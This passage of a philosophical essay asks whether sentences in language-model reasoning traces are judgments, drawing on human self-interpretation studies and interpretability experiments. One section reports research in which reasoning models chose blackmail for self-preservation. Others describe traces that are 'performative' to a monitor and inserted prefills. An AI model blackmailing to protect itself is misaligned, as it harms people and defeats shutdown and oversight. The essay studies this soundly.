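"3,760" is available to guide the model's next action almost at once, since the model's actions are mostly the tokens it writes. The test also requires that no further cognitive activity happen in between, which is harder to satisfy. Before "3,760" affects the total, the model has to embed it, compute its keys and values, and read these at "Total:".

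Storage and retrieval don't disqualify a human judgment, so they shouldn't disqualify this line either. The same line can settle a question in one trace and be a first attempt in another, depending on whether the later step could still leave the question open. We can't determine this from the attention formula, because the same operations could copy "3,760" into the addition, or compare it with a fresh estimate of 47 × 80 and lead the model to write "wait, that's wrong".

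One of Carruthers' three routes from a sentence to a belief, the consistency route, depends on a belief about oneself. A transformer doesn't need such a belief to use the number. The attention formula has no term for who wrote a token or whether the writer believed it, so at "Total:" the model can attend to the number just as it attends to the 86 in the user's question. Training may have made the model likely to continue consistently with what it has already written, but this could come from learning to continue text rather than from wanting to live up to its own opinions.

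The commitment route isn't needed either, because a model can add 282 to 3,760 without representing that it has committed itself to anything. Perhaps some models do represent their own commitments in longer traces.

The remaining route is testimony, in which a person checks their own sentence before accepting it. A model's own words come in by the same route as the user's, and the model can check them, but nothing in the mechanism forces it to. If it adds 3,760 to 282 without reconsidering the product, the line passes this part of the test more easily than an inner sentence does on Carruthers' account. If it checks the line and could have rejected it, the line was only an input.

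The line also has to conclude a piece of reasoning. By the time the software samples "3,760", the model may have already computed the product in layer 40 at the equals sign. Higher layers could then use it immediately, at that position and later ones. In that case the model reached the conclusion before the token was written, and "3,760" looks more like a report of it, even if the model later uses the token as an input.

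### When the draw settles the answer

Suppose instead that the model is much less sure. At the equals sign it gives "3,760" a probability of 0.48 and "3,670" a probability of 0.46. The software draws "3,670", and the model adds 282 and gets 3,952. On another run with the same text, the software might draw "3,760" and the model would get 4,042, because only the draw settles which product the model uses.

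This counts against a simple report reading, since the model had not already concluded that the product was 3,670. It seems to favor the constitutive reading, on which the model settles the question by writing the line, but the software chose between the two numbers at random, regardless of which was true. If someone can't decide between 3,760 and 3,670, tosses a coin and writes down "3,670", they have picked a number to work with, but most people wouldn't say they had judged it to be the right one. Neither would Shah and Velleman, who think a judgment has to aim at the truth.

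The near-tie also resembles the low certainty that Munroe thinks separates a guess from a judgment. The resemblance isn't exact, because a model might split its probability between "3,760" and "3760" without any uncertainty about the product, and the draw would then settle only the punctuation. But when the options are different answers, a near-tie suggests that the model hasn't reached a view. The draw therefore matters most when the line is least like a judgment. When "3,760" has a probability of 0.97, the line looks much more like a judgment, but the draw will almost always select "3,760" anyway.

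The model could still correct the number it drew by writing "check: 40 × 80 is 3,200 and 7 × 80 is 560, so it's 3,760". If it never checks, "3,670" does determine the total it gives, but only because of what the model did with the number afterwards.

Sampling supports the constitutive reading better for decisions than for judgments. The model could also have started with 50 × 86 = 4,300 and subtracted 3 × 86 = 258, which also gives 4,042. If both methods were about equally likely, the random draw settled which one the model used. An arbitrary choice between two good methods can still be a decision, but an arbitrary choice between two answers is a poor example of a judgment.

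In a longer trace, early draws can also affect the conclusion indirectly. For example, a model might be working out whether a contract allows a tenant to keep a dog. If the software happens to draw a sentence about the noise clause, the model may follow that line of thought and end up nearly certain that the answer is no. With another draw, it might have noticed an exception for small pets. The answer wasn't settled before the trace began, but by the last line the written reasons strongly favored one answer. This is good evidence that the earlier sentences were inputs. It doesn't show that the last sentence was the judgment, because the model may have reached its conclusion in the layers just before writing it.

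It would be odd if the constitutive reading depended on chance. The software can also be set to take the most probable token every time. It would then write "3,760" on every run, even if the probabilities were as close as 0.48 and 0.46. It's hard to believe that this setting could turn a line from a judgment into something else.

A better argument for the constitutive reading is based on what information passes between positions. If the product appears only in the last layer, later positions can't use it until the model writes it down, so writing it is at least part of what makes it available for the rest of the calculation. If the product appears in layer 40, higher layers at later positions can use it without the text. Where the product appears may vary between models and from one line to the next.

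## Words the speaker did not choose: exchanged speech in people and inserted text in models

When a model adds up the tiles, the finished text can't show whether it relied on the product it wrote or the one it computed before writing, because the two normally agree. Researchers can separate them by inserting a word the model didn't choose into its output, and psychologists can do much the same to people. Both kinds of experiment bear on the interpretive sensory-access theory, according to which people learn what they think by interpreting their own words and behavior. If this is the only way speakers learn what they have judged, they should often accept planted words as their own.

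### Saying "gray" and hearing "green"

Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, gave 78 Swedish speakers a Stroop test, in which people name the color a word is printed in and ignore the color it spells. If "green" appears in gray letters, the right answer is "gray". Participants named the colors of 250 words and heard their own voices through a sound-insulating headset. An experimenter secretly recorded some of their answers. Up to four times, the headset played one of these recordings while the participant said something else, and blocked the sound of the real answer. Someone who said "grå" (gray) would hear themselves say "grön" (green), or the reverse. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

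The planted word was always the one spelled on the screen, so it sounded like a mistake people make in this test. When the recording started within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the real word, participants noticed 32% of the exchanges, and only 4% with certainty. When the timing was worse, they noticed about 55%. The team counted generously, including cases where participants said something had seemed odd only after the experimenters revealed the trick.

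Participants missed 91 of the 155 exchanges the team analyzed. In 35 of these cases, they answered the question with the word they had heard. In 15, they corrected themselves, for example by saying "I mean gray". In another 27, they gave the word they had really said, but explained afterwards that they thought they were correcting a mistake. The other 14 were unclear. So they took the planted word to be their own in 77 of the 91 missed exchanges (85%), or about half of all 155.

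On the standard account of speech, people have a clear message in mind before they speak and check their words against it, so a wrong word should be obvious to them. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) argue in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* that the message is often vague until people say it, and that they listen to themselves partly to find out what they mean. Carruthers has a similar view of inner speech, but he thinks there was a definite thought behind the words, which the speaker has to reconstruct.

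The experiment shows much more about speech than about judgment. In 42 of the missed exchanges, participants thought they had said the wrong color but still knew the right one. They had judged that the letters were gray, and hearing themselves say "green" didn't change that judgment. The 35 participants' answers that repeated the planted word don't show whether it changed their judgment, because they were asked what they had said, not what color they had seen.

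### The dispute over the exchanged words

In a published commentary, critics objected that participants had noticed most of the exchanges. They calculated a detection rate of about 73% by including trials that the team had left out. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) replied in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* that people who have caught one exchange start listening for others, so their later trials measure how well they spot a trick they know about. The team had excluded 129 such trials. Counting only the first exchange each participant heard avoids this problem and gives a detection rate of 38%. This seems the fairest figure, and it means that most people missed the exchange.

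The critics also thought that the planted word might have been only a distraction. A voice in headphones doesn't sound quite like one's own, and participants could still feel their mouths move and hear themselves through the bones of the skull. The study had no condition with someone else's voice, which it needed to show that people were relying on their own voices in particular. Lind and colleagues answered that it wouldn't matter if a stranger's voice worked too, because on their theory people use any speech that is plausible enough in context. This reply is consistent, but it makes the result weaker evidence about how people treat their own words.

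The third criticism was that the Stroop test is demanding and leaves people with less capacity to monitor their speech. The team thought the test made monitoring unusually easy, since there was a right answer and participants could remember the letters. Both could be true, because the test makes a mistake easy to check but also makes this particular mistake easy to believe. The team expects that someone who named a picture of a cat and heard "mat" would reject the word, because nobody would call a cat a mat. An interpretive theory therefore predicts only that people will accept planted words that make sense.

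People with direct knowledge of their judgments might also accept the exchanged words. Someone could know directly that they had judged the letters to be gray and still rely on hearing to find out which word they had said. The words were also spoken aloud, and a headset cannot exchange words in inner speech.

### A walk, an essay and a nod

Carruthers relies mainly on other evidence, in which people are wrong about their attitudes and not just their words. In the most famous case, surgeons had treated a patient's epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of his brain. In such patients each half sees only the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can speak. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga reported that when experimenters showed the word "Walk!" to the right half of the patient's brain, the patient got up and began to leave. When they asked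 where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke from the house.

The speaking half of the brain hadn't seen the instruction, so it apparently interpreted the movement and supplied an intention to fit. The patient didn't present this as a guess. The case is good evidence that interpreting oneself can feel just like knowing one's own mind. Carruthers needs this to explain why people think they have direct access. But the case does little to show that people with intact brains lack direct access, because the surgery had cut the route through which the speaking half could have learned the real cause. Even someone who normally knew their intentions directly would have to guess after that surgery. The case also concerns an intention rather than a judgment, and the patient may really have intended to get a Coke once he had mentioned one.

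The essay studies are closer to ordinary judgment. As Carruthers describes them, experimenters get students who oppose higher tuition fees to write an essay in favor of them. Some students think they have little choice, while others sign a statement that they are taking part freely. The two groups usually argue equally well, but only the students who think they chose freely then report weaker opposition to higher fees, or even support for them. Students therefore treat what they wrote as a sign of their own attitude, or at least adjust what they report, only when they also see themselves as having chosen to write it.

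Carruthers thinks these students haven't changed their minds before they answer. He thinks they feel bad because they seem to have freely done something harmful, so they try out possible answers and pick the one that makes them feel better, such as "I don't really oppose the increase". If experimenters first ask how important the issue is, students instead call it unimportant, then report the same opposition as before. Carruthers argues that a student who was directly aware of still opposing the increase would know that denying it was a lie, and would feel worse.

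This is a strong argument that people can misreport their beliefs, including beliefs about things that matter to them. But the students might form a new belief while answering. Carruthers rejects this because their attitudes change only when they get a chance to express them, and he doesn't see how a question alone could produce a new belief. Yet trying out "I don't really oppose the increase" and finding that it feels right is similar to how people sometimes make up their minds. If so, the students' reports are accurate, though they reached their new view for bad reasons. The studies also give the students a strong motive to answer a particular way, which someone working out whether 2100 is a leap year doesn't have.

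In the nodding studies, the experimenters supplied a movement instead of words. Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty asked people to nod or shake their heads while listening to a message, supposedly to test the headphones. People who nodded found the message more convincing than people who shook their heads when its arguments were good, and less convincing when they were bad. Briñol and Petty concluded that nodding makes people more confident in whatever they are thinking, including the thought that an argument is bad.

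Carruthers sees this as another case of people treating their own behavior as evidence about their attitudes. If he is right, nodding can make someone more confident without giving them a better reason to be. But the study, which shows that nodding affects what people think, doesn't show that they were wrong about what they thought, since anyone who became more confident by nodding and then reported being confident was correct.

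Carruthers' opponents usually accept that people sometimes learn what they think by interpreting themselves, but hold that at other times people have direct access to their thoughts. He replies that nobody has explained when people use each method in a way that fits all the data. This is a fair challenge, since the students were answering a simple question about a belief they had every reason to have in mind. However, the first commenter on his essay pointed out that people could make such mistakes and still know their own minds better than they know other people's. Ruling this out would require comparing how often people are wrong about each.

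### "I shall walk to the bank"

If people have to interpret their own inner speech, it is odd that they never seem to find it ambiguous. A friend who hears "I shall walk to the bank" might wonder whether the speaker means the river or the place where they keep their money, but the person who thinks the sentence never does. It seems natural to conclude that they already know what they meant.

Carruthers answers that people interpret themselves and others in the same way at first, but check the result only for others. The mindreading faculty quickly produces an interpretation of a friend's remark. Because other people can mislead, it prompts the listener to stop and think if the interpretation has little support, if another is also plausible, or if a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. The shortcut behind the illusion of immediacy applies to one's own sentences. The faculty stops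 at the first interpretation, so the person never notices that there was anything to interpret.

This would explain why people feel no doubt, but not why they are right. Someone who always accepted the first interpretation should sometimes get it wrong and go to the river when they needed cash. Carruthers could add that a person who has just been worrying about an overdraft still has money on their mind when the sentence arrives, so the first interpretation will almost always be correct. This is plausible, but it means that the person understands the sentence partly because of what they were already thinking. Carruthers could say that these leftover thoughts only influence the interpretation, and that the mindreading faculty doesn't consult them. It would be useful to change the earlier thoughts while leaving the sentence alone, and see whether the reported meaning changes, which is possible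 in a language model.

### Did the model mean to say "bread"?

Users and developers can sometimes write part of a model's reply, called a prefill, and the model then continues as though it had written that part. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used prefills to test whether Anthropic's Claude models can tell which words they meant. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

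This answer alone doesn't show that the model used information about its earlier states. It could have reread the sentence and inferred that it wouldn't have produced "bread" because the word is unrelated to the rest, as any reader of the conversation could. It could also have used what it computed before "bread" appeared, perhaps including a plan to produce something else. This is possible in principle because results from earlier positions remain available in the key-value cache.

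To find out, Lindsey changed the model's earlier computation without changing the text. Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words, which gave a vector that roughly represents bread. Using a technique called concept injection, Lindsey then added this vector to the activations at the original sentence, before the inserted word. The model became less likely to call "bread" an accident. In one example it answered that it had meant the word and made up a reason, then retracted the claim because the reason was so strange.

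Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls:

| What Lindsey changed | What it tested | Result in Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | How often the model disowns an inserted word | It usually called the word an accident |
| Added the matching concept before the word | Whether earlier states affect the answer | It called the word an accident less often |
| Added an unrelated concept before the word | Whether any interference would do | No comparable effect |
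| Added the matching concept after the word | Whether the concept has to come first | No comparable effect |

Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection hadn't replaced what the model had read. Of the nine Claude models in the main comparison, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. The scoring may make the effect look somewhat cleaner than it was. If a model claimed the word and then backed down, as in the "bread" example, Lindsey did not count this as calling the word an accident.

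In a different experiment from the same paper, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. Opus 4.1 did best, and with the best settings it noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. None of the models that Anthropic had released to the public reported an injected thought in 100 trials with no injection.

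### Replications and doubts

Other researchers have since repeated the injected-thought experiment on models whose weights are public. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which is particularly relevant to the "bread" case, describes injecting a concept into Qwen-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation. The injection was over by the time the question came, so the concept could affect the answer only through the cache. The model still showed signs of detecting it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by another team, reports that a small amount of extra training let models detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts, including ones they hadn't trained on, with no false alarms.

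*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) presents evidence that models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliably identifying what. When they name the wrong concept, it is unrelated to the injected one. The paper compares this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up the details.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models recognize an injection as an injection. They added a condition in which the prompt itself pushed the model toward a concept, without changing its activations. Four open models often called these cases injections too, even after the researchers explained the difference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models are probably responding to anything unusual. They point out that a simple program could report "my activations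 were altered" whenever a certain number got too high, and nobody would say it was monitoring its own thoughts.

These criticisms apply less well to the "bread" experiment. If the model could detect only that its state was unusual, an injection should make it more likely to say that something had gone wrong. Instead it became less likely to say so, and only when the injected concept matched the word. The model was therefore using some information about the content of its earlier states.

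But the model may only have checked whether "bread" was a word it might have expected, without using anything like an intention. With bread already represented at the earlier positions, the word would fit better with what came before. A control like the one Singh and colleagues used would help test this. If mentioning a bakery earlier in the conversation had the same effect as the injection, the model would probably be judging how well the word fits, not remembering a plan to say it.

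Models also answer this sort of question inconsistently. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied ten open models in cases where inserted text had changed how they responded. On average, the models said they had intended 25.3% of these replies, and some gave very different answers when asked about tampering instead.

### Disowning the words and rejecting the opinion

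The "bread" experiment used single words that didn't express a view. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted opinions instead. They wrote 1,527 questions offering a choice between two options, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept only those a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They inserted text arguing for one side, either in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its words, and separately checked whether it had kept the inserted opinion.

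When inserted text went against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference, the model recognized it as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was. It never identified text it had written itself as foreign. With more explicit prompting, it recognized up to 95% of insertions in its reasoning, so the lower figures partly reflect how the researchers asked.

Recognizing the inserted text and rejecting its opinion were largely separate. When the researchers put the text in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted opinion in 49% of cases, but in about half of those it still said all the words were its own. In another 11% of cases, it recognized the text as foreign but kept the opinion. Across all the models, how well they recognized insertions barely correlated with how often they rejected the opinion. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether the models disowned the text, while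 an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer.

The models that said the words were theirs but rejected the opinion resemble the participants who thought they had said "green" but knew the letters were gray. Both accepted the planted words as their own without accepting their content. The resemblance is limited, because a person who reads gray letters as gray has evidence in front of them, while the model returned to a preference it may have no reasons for. A model can also change its mind about an opinion that was its own. Still, a speaker's answer to "did you say that?" is a poor guide to whether it has made the judgment the words express.

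Models may also claim words as their own for reasons that have little to do with who wrote them. When Wang and colleagues showed models records of programming work, some models were more likely to claim the successful attempts than the failed ones. People do this too, and it would be natural to call it self-interpretation in their case, since they would be inferring from the work's success that it was probably theirs.

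### Access to what came before the words

If Lindsey's interpretation is correct, a model answering the question about "bread" uses earlier states that never appeared in the text, a kind of access that Carruthers thinks people lack. Its mistake shows this, since a model that relied only on the words would have given the same answer with or without the injection. The mistakes in the human studies suggest the opposite about people, since the students apparently went wrong by relying on what they had done.

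The model could still lack the direct self-knowledge that Carruthers' opponents believe in. It could be using its earlier states as one more piece of evidence to infer that it probably meant the word. The reason it invented for saying "bread" is much like the patient's explanation about the Coke. Carruthers' theory combines two claims, that people have only sensory evidence about their attitudes and that they have to interpret it. The second claim might be true of a model even if the first is not. As Singh and colleagues note, it is easier to show that a model knows about itself by inference than that it has a special ability to inspect its own states.

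This evidence doesn't directly show whether the words are judgments. The view that people make judgments by saying sentences to themselves is about sentences they produce, so it doesn't imply that a planted sentence is a judgment. As with the confabulation studies, how a speaker knows what it has judged is a separate question from what the judgment is.

There is an indirect connection, though. If a model can correctly say that it meant one word and not another because it had already settled on the first, then the word reports an earlier choice. The "bread" experiment can't establish this for judgments, because the word that comes to mind when reading a sentence isn't a conclusion about what is true. The tile sum would be a better test. An experimenter could insert "3,670" after "47 × 80 =" and ask the model whether it meant that number. If the model said no because it had already computed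 3,760 at the equals sign, it had probably reached its conclusion before writing anything. If it said no only after multiplying again, its answer would show that it can do arithmetic, but not what it had concluded before.

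## Answers fixed early and steps altered midway: what experiments show trace sentences do

When a model writes "47 × 80 = 3,760", it may have already settled on the product, or it may still check it. To find out, researchers can examine the model partway through a trace and see how early they can predict its answer, which bears mainly on whether a line reports a judgment already made. They can also alter a line and see whether the answer changes, which bears mainly on whether the line is an input to a later judgment.

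### Predicting the answer before the text gives it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large models with public weights, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Both answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning.

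The team tried three ways to predict the model's eventual choice, right or wrong, from successive points in the trace. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the choice from the model's internal activations. They also cut the trace off and forced the model to choose immediately. Third, they had a different language model, the monitor, read the text so far and name the option the text pointed to, if any. If the probe and the forced answer predict the choice well before the monitor can, the text lags behind the model's internal state, and the team calls it "performative".

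Many of the MMLU traces were performative. R1's probe predicted the choice correctly 88% of the time, averaged over the whole trace, compared with about 28% by chance, and it beat chance even while the model was still processing the question. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in option B before the trace began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

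On GPQA, the probe and the forced answers started out much less accurate and improved gradually, at a rate similar to the monitor's. The table gives the average difference between the monitor's rate of improvement and each other method's. A number near 0 means that, as the trace went on, the answer became easier to predict from the text about as quickly as from inside the model.

| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
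|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is much clearer in R1 than in GPT-OSS. The probes might have done worse on GPQA because the team trained them only on MMLU, but the forced answers, which needed no training, showed the same pattern.

The size of the model matters too. In a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. So when a large model writes "the answer must be B", the answer could already have been fixed before that line, while a smaller model might need the preceding lines to reach it.

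The team also ended R1's traces as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, this kept 97% of the original accuracy and cut the text by 68%. Most of what R1 would have written after that point therefore made little difference to its accuracy. Those lines are poor candidates for judgments because they rarely settled the answer to the question.

### Hunches, recalled facts and judgments

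A probe can predict an answer that the model hasn't yet settled on. If a customer always orders the soup, a waiter can predict the order before the customer opens the menu. Similarly, a model's activations might show a strong leaning toward option B that further reasoning could still reverse.

This happened in another of R1's traces, where the question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the answer that would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model considered how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. We can't tell from the probe's 90% confidence whether R1 had judged the Python 2 answer to be right and then changed its mind, or had only been leaning that way.

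A probe may also compute part of the answer itself. A simpler probe that used one position at a time was right only 32% of the time. The successful probe combined information from many positions, so it might have worked out an answer that the model hadn't yet reached. To rule this out, the team trained another probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. But random labels have no pattern to learn, so even a probe that could work out real answers from the question would have failed on them.

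The forced answers are better evidence, because the model produces them itself. If R1 picks B when someone cuts it off after one sentence, it can at least reach B with almost no further text. But a demand for an answer can make someone form a view they didn't have. A person who has just read a question may say "B, I suppose" when pressed, and that doesn't show they had judged B correct before anyone asked.

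Even when the answer to a recall question is settled from the start, the trace may contain no judgment. R1 may have started with something like a standing belief about what "New World Order" meant, and its later line about option B would then report that belief. The harder GPQA questions are more likely to require a judgment, and on those the text and the internal state develop together. This is evidence against treating the whole trace as a report, but it doesn't show which line, if any, was the judgment.

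### Whether "wait" marks a change of mind

Reasoning models often write things like "wait, that's wrong" or "let me reconsider". If a model wrote these when its answer was never in doubt, they would be the clearest sign that its reasoning was a performance. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark corrections, sudden realizations and reconsiderations in the traces. They then compared the traces in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout with all the others.

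In R1's MMLU traces, turning points made up 2.0% of the steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. These figures show that turning points are about twice as common when the answer isn't fixed from the start, but they don't establish the team's stronger conclusion that turning points usually reflect real uncertainty inside the model. Even when the probe was confident throughout, the models wrote some "waits" with no visible change of mind.

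The timing is even less clear. If a "wait" reported a change of mind, it should come just after a jump in the probe's prediction. R1's reconsiderations tended to follow such jumps on MMLU, but not on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, turning points seemed more often to come before the jumps, as they would if writing "wait" helped cause the change. These results also varied with how large a jump the team counted and how many steps ahead they looked.

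A model can also write "wait" partly out of habit. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model distilled from R1 (trained on R1's output). When they blocked "wait", "however" and similar words, the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems barely changed, and its answers became about 1,000 tokens shorter. The model could still have corrected itself in other words, so this result is better evidence about these particular words than about checking in general. The team also inserted one "wait" into traces that had none, which made the model about 100 times more likely to write another within the next 20 tokens. The later "waits" were partly a response to the inserted one, whether or not the model had found anything to correct.

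### Resampling a sentence

The simplest way to find out whether a sentence matters is to remove or change it. In early work of this kind, Lanham and colleagues (2023) forced models to answer before finishing a trace, and inserted mistakes into traces to see whether the conclusions would change accordingly. If a model gives the same answer however much of the trace it has written, it probably didn't need the trace.

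Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, point out a problem with forcing an early answer. A sentence may lead the model to do a calculation 20 lines later that the answer depends on. If the experimenter stops the model right after that sentence, the calculation never happens and the sentence seems useless. Their alternative is to let the model carry on. They deleted a sentence and everything after it, had the model write a new continuation 100 times, and kept the runs in which the replacement sentence meant something different. They compared these with 100 runs that kept the original sentence:

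importance = the sum over all answers a of p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here q(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a with the original sentence, and p(a) is the share with a different one. Suppose 80% of runs end in "19" and 20% in "20" with the original sentence, but 40% and 60% do with a different one. The original sentence's importance is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. If replacing the sentence didn't change these shares, its importance would be 0.

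The team applied this to 20 traces from a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The sentences that mattered most were usually plans or expressions of doubt, including backtracking. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less, although calculations had ranked highest when the team used forced answers instead.

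One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially headed toward an answer of 20. In sentence 13, it began converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and the chance of a correct answer rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model identified the conflict with 20, checked its arithmetic, and eventually explained that the leading zero in the first digit's binary form doesn't count.

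Sentence 13 is a strong example of an input, but it is more like a decision about how to find the number of digits than a judgment about what that number is. The line that gives the result of the conversion looks much more like a judgment, but it may score low on importance, because once the model has started the conversion it will nearly always get the same result. A high importance score therefore doesn't identify judgments, and neither does a low one, since a sentence can also score low because it is irrelevant.

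The team also found that some attention heads consistently focus on a few earlier sentences, which they call "broadcasting" sentences. These were again mostly plans, doubts and checks. This focus on a few sentences is closer to the selective broadcasting in global workspace theory than the mere availability of every sentence in a trace to later positions.

### Sentences that come back

A model may write the same idea again after someone deletes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until a sentence's content no longer appeared anywhere later in the trace. They tested four reasoning models in an existing scenario where a model can blackmail someone, apparently to protect itself.

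Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and affected the choice more. The team suggests that the self-preservation sentences were closer to after-the-fact rationalizations than to causes of the decision.

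This is strong evidence that those sentences weren't inputs to judgment. It is also evidence that they weren't judgments themselves, since a judgment should be available to guide action. But they may not have been accurate reports either. For example, someone who has decided to leave a party because they are bored may say they have an early start tomorrow, but they would leave even without that excuse.

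The team also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by people or taken from other traces usually had little effect on the final choice. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The models often ignored the outside sentences or quickly dropped them. Editing a trace by hand can therefore make its sentences look less influential than they are.

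In another experiment, the team gave a model a hint that a professor favored a particular answer, which was wrong. They chose 40 problems on which the hint worked, and for each problem a trace that never mentioned the hint. They then copied the beginning of each trace into a conversation without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. This shows that the sentences could act as inputs, because the model in the new conversation had no other way to pick up the bias. In the original conversation, the model could also see the hint, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the hint's effect there came through the trace.

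### Traces about the wrong problem

Some models do well after training on traces unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and a correct path. For some models, the team swapped the traces so that each maze was paired with the search of a different maze. A program then checked whether each step in a model's trace made sense for the maze the model was given.

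A model trained without traces found a correct path 10.0% of the time on mazes like those in training. Training with correct traces raised this to 79.9%, and training with swapped traces raised it to 83.3%, even though the model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid one. A line in one of its traces might explore a square that is a wall in the actual maze, so a reader couldn't treat it as a judgment about that maze. Learning to write such lines still greatly improved the model's results, perhaps because the extra positions gave it more room to compute or because the longer examples made training easier, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

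Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, obtained quite different results with artificial word problems, for which a program can also check every step. Their model trained on swapped traces solved 82% of problems no longer than its training problems, but a model trained with no traces solved 88%. On longer problems, the swapped-trace model solved about 17%, barely more than the 15% it would have scored by always answering 0. A model trained on correct traces solved between 58% and 83% of these longer problems, so the content of the trace clearly mattered in this task.

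But the trace didn't have to be in readable sentences. When the team jumbled the words and numbers in the first 30% of sentences in each training trace, the model learned to write jumbled text too. It still solved 75% of the longest problems in the training range, compared with 25% for the model with no traces. The jumbled text contained the right names and numbers, and the model could evidently use some of them. This fits Levy and colleagues' view that trace tokens carry a state that drives the answer without explaining it.

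These are small models with unusual training, but larger ones provide some similar evidence. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating traces as thoughts, describes Llama and Qwen models that answered questions better after training on incorrect traces with correct answers than after training on correct traces. So even if a model performs much worse without its trace, we can't infer that the trace's sentences were judgments, or even true.

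### Whether models check their own sentences

On Carruthers' testimony route, a person checks their own inner sentence roughly as they would check a friend's remark. An experimenter can test whether a model does the same by giving it an identical claim from two sources. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The errors ranged from "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1 to mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Tsui then measured how often the model reached the right answer in each case:

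blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is the model's) / (success rate when it is the user's)

For example, if a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The average across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. A model might correct a user who claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply contained the same claim, it might end the reply without correcting it.

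These models therefore don't treat their own words as they would a friend's, so the testimony route describes them poorly. A sentence doesn't become a judgment just because it guides the rest of the reply unchecked, although that meets one of Carruthers' conditions for a judgment and so seems to support the constitutive reading. The model would correct anyone else who said that 1 + 1 is 3, so it is hard to believe that it had come to think so itself.

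Besides the apparent speaker, the comparison also changed where the error appeared. An error in a user's message comes before a new reply, which is a natural place to disagree, while an error in the model's own reply comes in the middle of it. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two changes. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from a tendency to continue a text in the same direction, whoever wrote it.

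Training seems to explain much of the difference. Tsui found that ordinary training examples rarely contain words such as "wait" or "however", whereas examples written by reasoning models contain many. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% with no further training. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included self-correction reduced it by 76.0%. In reasoning models the blind spot was small, and when it was negative, they were slightly better at correcting their own errors than the user's.

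One distilled R1 model reached the right answer on the hardest set about 49% of the time, whether the error was its own or the user's. A small blind spot therefore doesn't mean that a model checks its sentences reliably, since it may treat both kinds of error alike and still miss many of each.

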